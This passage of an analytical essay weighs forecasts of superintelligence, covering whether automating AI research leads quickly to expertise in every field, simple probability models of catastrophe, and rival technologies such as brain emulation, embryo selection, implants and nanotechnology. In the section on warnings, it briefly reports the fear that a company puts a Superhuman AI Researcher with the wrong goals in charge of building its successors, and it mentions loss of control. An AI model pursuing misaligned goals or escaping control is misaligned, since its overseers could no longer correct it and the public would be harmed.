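Narayanan and Kapoor have since founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to study what holds back AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and want to test whether it can automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions, while the 2026 essay says that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". It criticises both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat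 today's institutions as fixed. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, for example, the three want to know how to make trials faster.

They also ran a small test of the claim that AI can take over research. Leading agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This early result supports their view that a gap is opening between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

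### From AI research to every other field

The most important current disagreement is about how soon AI would become better than people at everything else if it became better than them at AI research.

Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project think the step could take months. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI. It falls a little short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which requires greatly exceeding the best experts in each field. But such a system would be expert in more fields than any person.

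Most of the forecasters' methods, such as extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can handle, stop at the Superhuman AI Researcher. To forecast beyond that point, they rely on the AI Futures Model, which treats expert-level ability in every field as another milestone of AI research. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

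Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines dispute this very step. They argue that AI companies will run short of data from other fields. A company can check within seconds whether a program runs, but to train an AI to manage a hospital or judge a merger, it needs records of many decisions and their outcomes. Some of those outcomes take years, and faster AI research wouldn't shorten the wait. Tadepalli says it is "generally plausible" that tasks that are hard to score will create this kind of bottleneck, but that he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

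He is right that METR's report on Anthropic provides no evidence about this step, but the report should still affect a sceptic's overall forecast. The chance of expert-level AI in every field by a given date is roughly the chance of automated AI research in time, multiplied by the chance that the rest then follows in time. Suppose METR's findings raise the first figure from 20% to 60%:

| Chance that the step succeeds in time | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
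|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 48% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% |

Both forecasters should triple their estimates, even though neither has learned anything about the step. Their estimates still differ by a factor of four. Raising the sceptic's 12% close to the AI Futures Project's range requires a separate argument.

Until recently, Patel was best known for arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job kept it from being useful. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasoning starts from mathematics, where models have solved famous problems without showing that they can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Mathematicians care about those abilities because they want understanding. AI companies mostly want cheaper training or better models, which they can measure, so a machine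 that is good only at well-defined problems would be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

Patel then argues that the gains will spread. In pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, researchers can measure progress by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. They could also test how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods that improve such scores, like the transformer, have tended to help in every area. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

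One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and in making the accompanying data. Patel answers the point about data with a study he funded of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The main improvements were in filtering text and generating artificial text, and machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

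That answers part of the objection. But pre-training mostly uses text that already exists, while the missing data in medicine or management concerns decisions and their results. Patel also concedes that today's models are worse than people at almost everything. The progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 brought AI only that far, and he gives no strong reason to think an equal amount would close the gap. It might, since improvements can suddenly become useful once a system is reliable enough to work alone. Still, this doubt makes his 2030 date easier to defend than the end of 2027.

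Tadepalli is also cautious because Google DeepMind, which he and others no longer considered a contender, has recently released models that compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance now decided which company leads, a company that was behind should find it harder to catch up. He acknowledges that the leaders may still have a larger advantage in unreleased models.

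Evidence from the next few years may settle the question. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028 and its performance in law, medicine and management then jumps within months, Lifland and Patel will have been right about the step from one to the other. If models keep getting cheaper and better at problems whose answers can be checked, but employers still find the models' judgement poor, the data bottleneck will look real.

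### When the forecast fails and the warnings come true

People who forecast superintelligence usually also warn of mass unemployment, new weapons, concentrated power or loss of control. Few of these dangers require a machine that surpasses people at virtually everything. A merely competent but very cheap program could displace office workers. An AI that helps an amateur make a pathogen needs to be good at biology, but it can be poor at unrelated tasks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems short of superintelligence found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026.

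Lifland and colleagues' most urgent warning is also about a specialized AI. They fear that companies will use a Superhuman AI Researcher with the wrong goals to build its successors, and that China could steal the method for making one. Even if AI then took 20 years to become superhuman in every other field, and their forecast for 2027 failed badly, a company would still have put an untrustworthy system in charge of its research.

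The risk of a catastrophe from AI combines two cases. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2050 is 40%, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with it and 5% without it. The total is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05

or 11%. A critic who proved that superintelligence was impossible would reduce this to 5%, which is much better but far from zero. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, made a similar point in response to Chollet: a technology can destroy us without being a new species.

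The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for regulation both before and after he greatly changed his view of how capable AI is likely to become. In *Superintelligence: Futurology vs. Science*, a response to newspaper headlines from January 2022, he wrote that nobody could seriously predict a date. He was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves but doubted that it would be wildly smarter, partly because some kinds of computation become exponentially harder as problems grow. He still wanted immediate regulation, because armed drones and biased decisions were already doing harm. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he had joined Geoffrey Hinton and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

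Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement, more uneven abilities and more gradual social change than believers do, but not a different overall direction. Since none is decisive, he says, sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right.

The best response still depends on whether AI becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose dangers include inequality and misuse. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, or at least slow down substantially, before anyone builds a Superhuman AI Researcher. Better protection against software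 attacks would help in either case, but a long pause would mean giving up a lot if an intelligence explosion was never going to happen.

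## Could another technology transform the world before superintelligence?

A forecast of superintelligence can also fail because something else changes the world first. The main candidates are copies of human brains running on computers, people whose parents chose or edited their genes for intelligence, implants that connect brains to machines, and machines that build things atom by atom. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a lasting ban could also stop AI development or delay it for decades. If brain copies did most jobs by 2045, or a war had destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, a forecast of superintelligence in 2050 would rest on assumptions that no longer held.

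The claim that another technology will transform the world before superintelligence is also a forecast. It depends on estimates of when each will arrive, and either estimate could be wrong.

### A model of the race

Suppose that superintelligence has the same chance *a* of arriving every year, a rival technology has a chance *b*, and neither affects the other. If both chances are small, we can ignore the possibility that they arrive in the same year. The chance that one of them arrives in a given year is then *a* + *b*, and the rival's share of it is the same every year. The chance that the rival comes first is therefore

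*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If AI has a 4% chance each year of transforming the world and a rival technology has a 1% chance, the rival comes first 20% of the time. With four unrelated rivals at 1% each, the chance that at least one beats AI rises to 50%, so many unlikely rivals together can matter more than any single one.

A constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for AI, because its funding and abilities are growing quickly. If AI's yearly chance starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point a year, the single rival's chance of arriving first falls from 20% to about 9%. If it rises by two points a year, the rival's chance falls to about 7%. The drop occurs because much of the original 20% came from later years, and AI has probably arrived by then.

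A late start lowers the rival's odds in the same way. Suppose the rival has no chance of arriving for 20 years and a 1% chance each year after that. If AI's chance stays at 4% a year, there is a 44% chance that AI won't have arrived by the time the rival becomes possible, so the rival arrives first about 9% of the time. If AI's chance instead rises by two points a year, the rival arrives first less than 0.1% of the time. The most useful thing to estimate about any rival is therefore the earliest date it could arrive.

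### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would not require understanding intelligence. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares it to running an old program on a new computer. A programmer can write software that makes the new computer behave like the old one, without knowing how the program works. To emulate a brain, researchers need cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each kind of brain cell responds to signals. Hanson expected all three within roughly a century.

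In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for the technology. They did not know how much biological detail an emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power for each level of detail and extended two trends in hardware:

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the ordinary computer trend |
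|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons that fire or don't | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" concluded that if modelling the brain's electrical activity captured enough detail, human emulations should be possible before mid-century, and emulations of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Its table gave 2019 as the date when a $1 million supercomputer could perform 10^18 operations a second. The first supercomputer to reach that speed did so in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

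Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. But according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), they had to guess how the neurons connect, using a brain scan a million times too coarse to show single cells.

Mapping the connections between neurons has become much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first complete map, which was of a tiny worm, and about $100 per neuron for recent work on young zebrafish. Recording what neurons do is harder. Nobody has yet captured every signal from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and the record is half of them for a few minutes.

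Brain emulation is most advanced in fruit flies. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The Verge reported that this was not a fly uploaded to a computer (cited in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026)). The model can't form memories, because the strengths of its connections never change (Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026)).

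Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that a human emulation whose neural connections couldn't change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to remember anything new. The 2026 forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the rules by which connections change over hours and days the critical uncertainty. Today's high-resolution imaging methods destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to look at the same connection before and after it changes.

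Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly-sized brain within three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range for human emulation to about 2100. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any one person.

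Other estimates of when brain emulation will arrive are just as wide. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) found a significant chance of success before 2064, if emulation is feasible. In Carboncopies' *Where We Go From Here*, a supporter of the technology would be extremely surprised to see it within 20 years and equally surprised not to see it within 100.

### "The Age of Em"

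In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) worked out what might happen if emulated people, or ems, came before other human-level AI. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times, so once ems were cheap they would displace people from most work. Hanson thought this might happen within perhaps a century, and that the economy might then double every few weeks. At one doubling every three weeks, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in a year. The era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it (MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*), though ems running a thousand times faster than people would experience it as a millennium or more.

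Hanson bet Joshua Fox at even odds that ems would come first, with each staking the future value of $3,000 invested in shares. The winner depends on which kind of machine is dominant when human-level AI first controls more computing power than people's brains contain. Hanson reasoned that bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes contain so much accumulated detail that people adapt old ones instead of designing replacements from scratch. Human minds contain at least as much detail, and the economy has adapted to them, so he expected ems to have a big advantage because they could take over all that detail at once.

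His argument was better than his conclusion. Language models do copy a great deal of human detail, but they get it from human writing, which is far easier to collect than brain scans.

Early ems would also be too expensive to start Hanson's new economy. The 2026 forum post estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to store the state of its connections. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI computing power the post's author expects to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 ems. If a chip costs $2 an hour, an em costs $40,000 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom's middle estimate was that computing gets ten times cheaper every 5.6 years, and at that rate the cost would take another 17 years to fall to $40 an hour.

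### Smarter people

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already test their embryos' genes and choose one with a higher predicted intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated the most this could raise IQ, assuming that the genetic potential of embryos from the same parents varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. Choosing the best of two embryos would raise IQ by 4.2 points on average, the best of ten by 11.5, and the best of 100 by only 18.8.

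Small gains in average IQ matter most at the extremes. If a group's average rose by 11.5 points and its spread stayed the same, people with IQs above 145 would be about nine times as common. But real tests predict much less than the ideal one. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to test 100 embryos and promising a gain of a little over six points, about a third of Shulman and Bostrom's maximum. Most IVF patients have only a few embryos, and about one American baby in 40 is born through IVF.

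Shulman and Bostrom also considered a much more powerful method, which is to select embryos over many generations in the laboratory. Ten generations might in theory add up to 130 IQ points. This would require growing eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells. Biologists have produced mice from eggs grown this way, but not people. Editing genes directly would need fewer generations, but thousands of genes each affect intelligence very slightly, and nobody knows which changes are safe to make together.

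The slowest step in genetic enhancement is waiting for the children to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 would begin a research career in about 2052, so enhancement can transform science first only if superintelligence is at least a generation away.

Brain-computer interfaces wouldn't require waiting for children to grow up, because an implant might let a healthy adult think together with a computer. The RAND panel expected this by 2010. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, said in 2017 that people without disabilities would be able to use such a device in eight to ten years. Neuralink first put an implant in a patient in 2024, and implants are still for patients, who mostly use them to control a computer. According to Schons, implanted chips usually record up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, or one in every 86 million in the brain.

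In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants connected to computers would help healthy people much. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, far more than anyone can think about, so faster input would not remove the bottleneck. The computer would also have to do much of the thinking, so the implant's usefulness would depend partly on progress in AI.

### Building with atoms

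In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that could position atoms precisely and build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one assembler and all its descendants each made a copy every 15 minutes, there would be more than a trillion after ten hours. They could make goods extremely cheaply and weapons in enormous numbers.

Some people expected another technology to transform the world before superintelligence. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* recounts that Yudkowsky argued in 1999 that transformative nanotechnology would probably appear "no later than 2010" and by default cause human extinction. This forecast was one reason he initially chose to work on building a superhuman AI quickly, as protection. Transformative nanotechnology did not appear by 2010.

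Nobody has built an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that one could not work as described, because the "fingers" that held the atoms would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Biologists have made more progress with proteins, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step toward molecular machines. AI now predicts proteins' shapes and helps design new ones, so his route, which was supposed to transform the world before AI did, increasingly depends on AI.

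### Wars, pandemics and bans

A disaster could also make a forecast of superintelligence wrong. A nuclear war, for example, could destroy data centres, power grids and the few factories that make advanced chips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. The specialists' figure works out to about 0.1% a year. If superintelligence has a 4% chance of arriving each year, such a war would come first between 2% and 3% of the time.

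Smaller wars are more likely and could still cause long delays. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so a conventional war there might set AI back by years. Unlike a rival technology, such a war would probably delay superintelligence without making the forecast irrelevant.

The tournament's specialists gave a 3% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.8%. They made these forecasts before AI was much help to biologists. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, warn that AI could help people design pathogens specifically to kill, which natural pathogens did not evolve to do. The risk would then rise with AI's abilities, and could peak before superintelligence arrives. An ordinary pandemic might hardly slow AI development, since GPT-3 came out during the first months of Covid-19.

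A lasting ban would give every rival more time. Suppose governments stopped work on superintelligence for 30 years while a rival kept its 1% chance a year. The rival would have a 26% chance of arriving during the ban. If AI went back to 4% a year afterwards, the rival's total chance of coming first would be

0.26 + 0.74 × 0.2

or about 41%, twice what it was without the ban.

Keeping a ban in force for 30 years would be difficult, because better algorithms allow equally capable AI to be trained with fewer chips. If the number needed keeps falling about threefold a year, as it has recently, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two in ten years. A ban would slow research on algorithms too, but inspectors who could find a large data centre might still miss a small one. Heritable gene editing is a partial precedent. Many countries prohibit it, and it has stayed rare,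 but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

### Rivals that depend on AI

The simple model treats the technologies as independent, but AI can speed up work on emulation. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool that traces neurons through images of brain tissue, cut the human checking needed for brain maps about 80-fold. If AI doubled the yearly chances of both superintelligence and emulation, to 8% and 2%, both would tend to come sooner, but emulation would still come first 20% of the time.

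AI probably speeds up its own development more than it speeds up neuroscience. Schons doubts that AI can dramatically shorten the whole process of brain emulation, because researchers still have to slice, stain and image tissue, and chemistry limits how fast they can do this. If AI multiplied the chance of superintelligence by five and the chance of emulation by only two, emulation would come first 9% of the time.

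Superintelligence might also make rival technologies, such as emulation of a person, possible soon after it arrives. The 2026 forum post estimates that even with the help of human-level or better AI, emulating a person would take at least six months and more realistically over a year. Someone could therefore correctly forecast emulation for 2045 without foreseeing that superintelligence would make it possible.

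### How the rivals' dates have turned out

The forecasts for these technologies should be judged for accuracy by the same standard as forecasts of AI. Another such forecast came in 2009, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his field could build a model of the human brain within ten years. The European Union later paid for a large research programme that he had proposed, which ended in 2023 without producing such a model.

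| Forecast | Made | Due | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative nanotechnology (Yudkowsky) | 1999 | By 2010 | Nobody has built an assembler |
| A working model of the human brain (Markram) | 2009 | 2019 | Simulations use guessed connections |
| Brain implants for healthy people (Musk) | 2017 | 2025–2027 | Patients have them |
| Emulation of simple mammals (Future of Humanity Institute) | 2008 | About 2030–2040 | Not due; fly models still lack memory |
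| Human-level AI (Hanson) | 2019 | 2119 or later | Not due |

The forecast dates that have passed were too early, as were Simon's and Good's for AI, and Musk's is only months away. By Fye and colleagues' standard, which allows an error of 30% of the horizon, Yudkowsky's and Markram's forecasts failed several years ago. These are a few enthusiasts' best-known claims, not a fair sample. But recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow, and the only similar case among its rivals is the falling cost of brain maps. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost billions of dollars and take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough.

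Hanson's forecast for AI looks much weaker than it did, though it has not been refuted. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had earlier asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialties had moved toward human ability in 20 years. They typically said 5–10%, which at a steady pace implies two to four centuries in total. Todd made a similar mistake when he expected test scores to rise by the same number of points each year. A field that seems to advance 5% in one 20-year period can advance much faster in the next.

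Other forecasters doubt Hanson's order of events. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about another of Hanson's bets, that ems would come before AI built in other ways. The 71 people who answered gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Hanson has more recently argued that falling birth rates will shrink the world economy and halt innovation, possibly before anyone builds human-level AI. That would be another way for AI forecasts to fail.

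In a recent interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Hanson described *The Age of Em* as a book about "a certain kind of AI". By that description, a world run by ems (brain emulations) would confirm a forecast that AI will transform the world, but refute one that named a different kind of AI. Hanson's bet with Fox depends on which kind it is. They agreed to judge whether the winning machines were closer to a copy of the cell connections in a particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's leading models are clearly closer to the algorithms.
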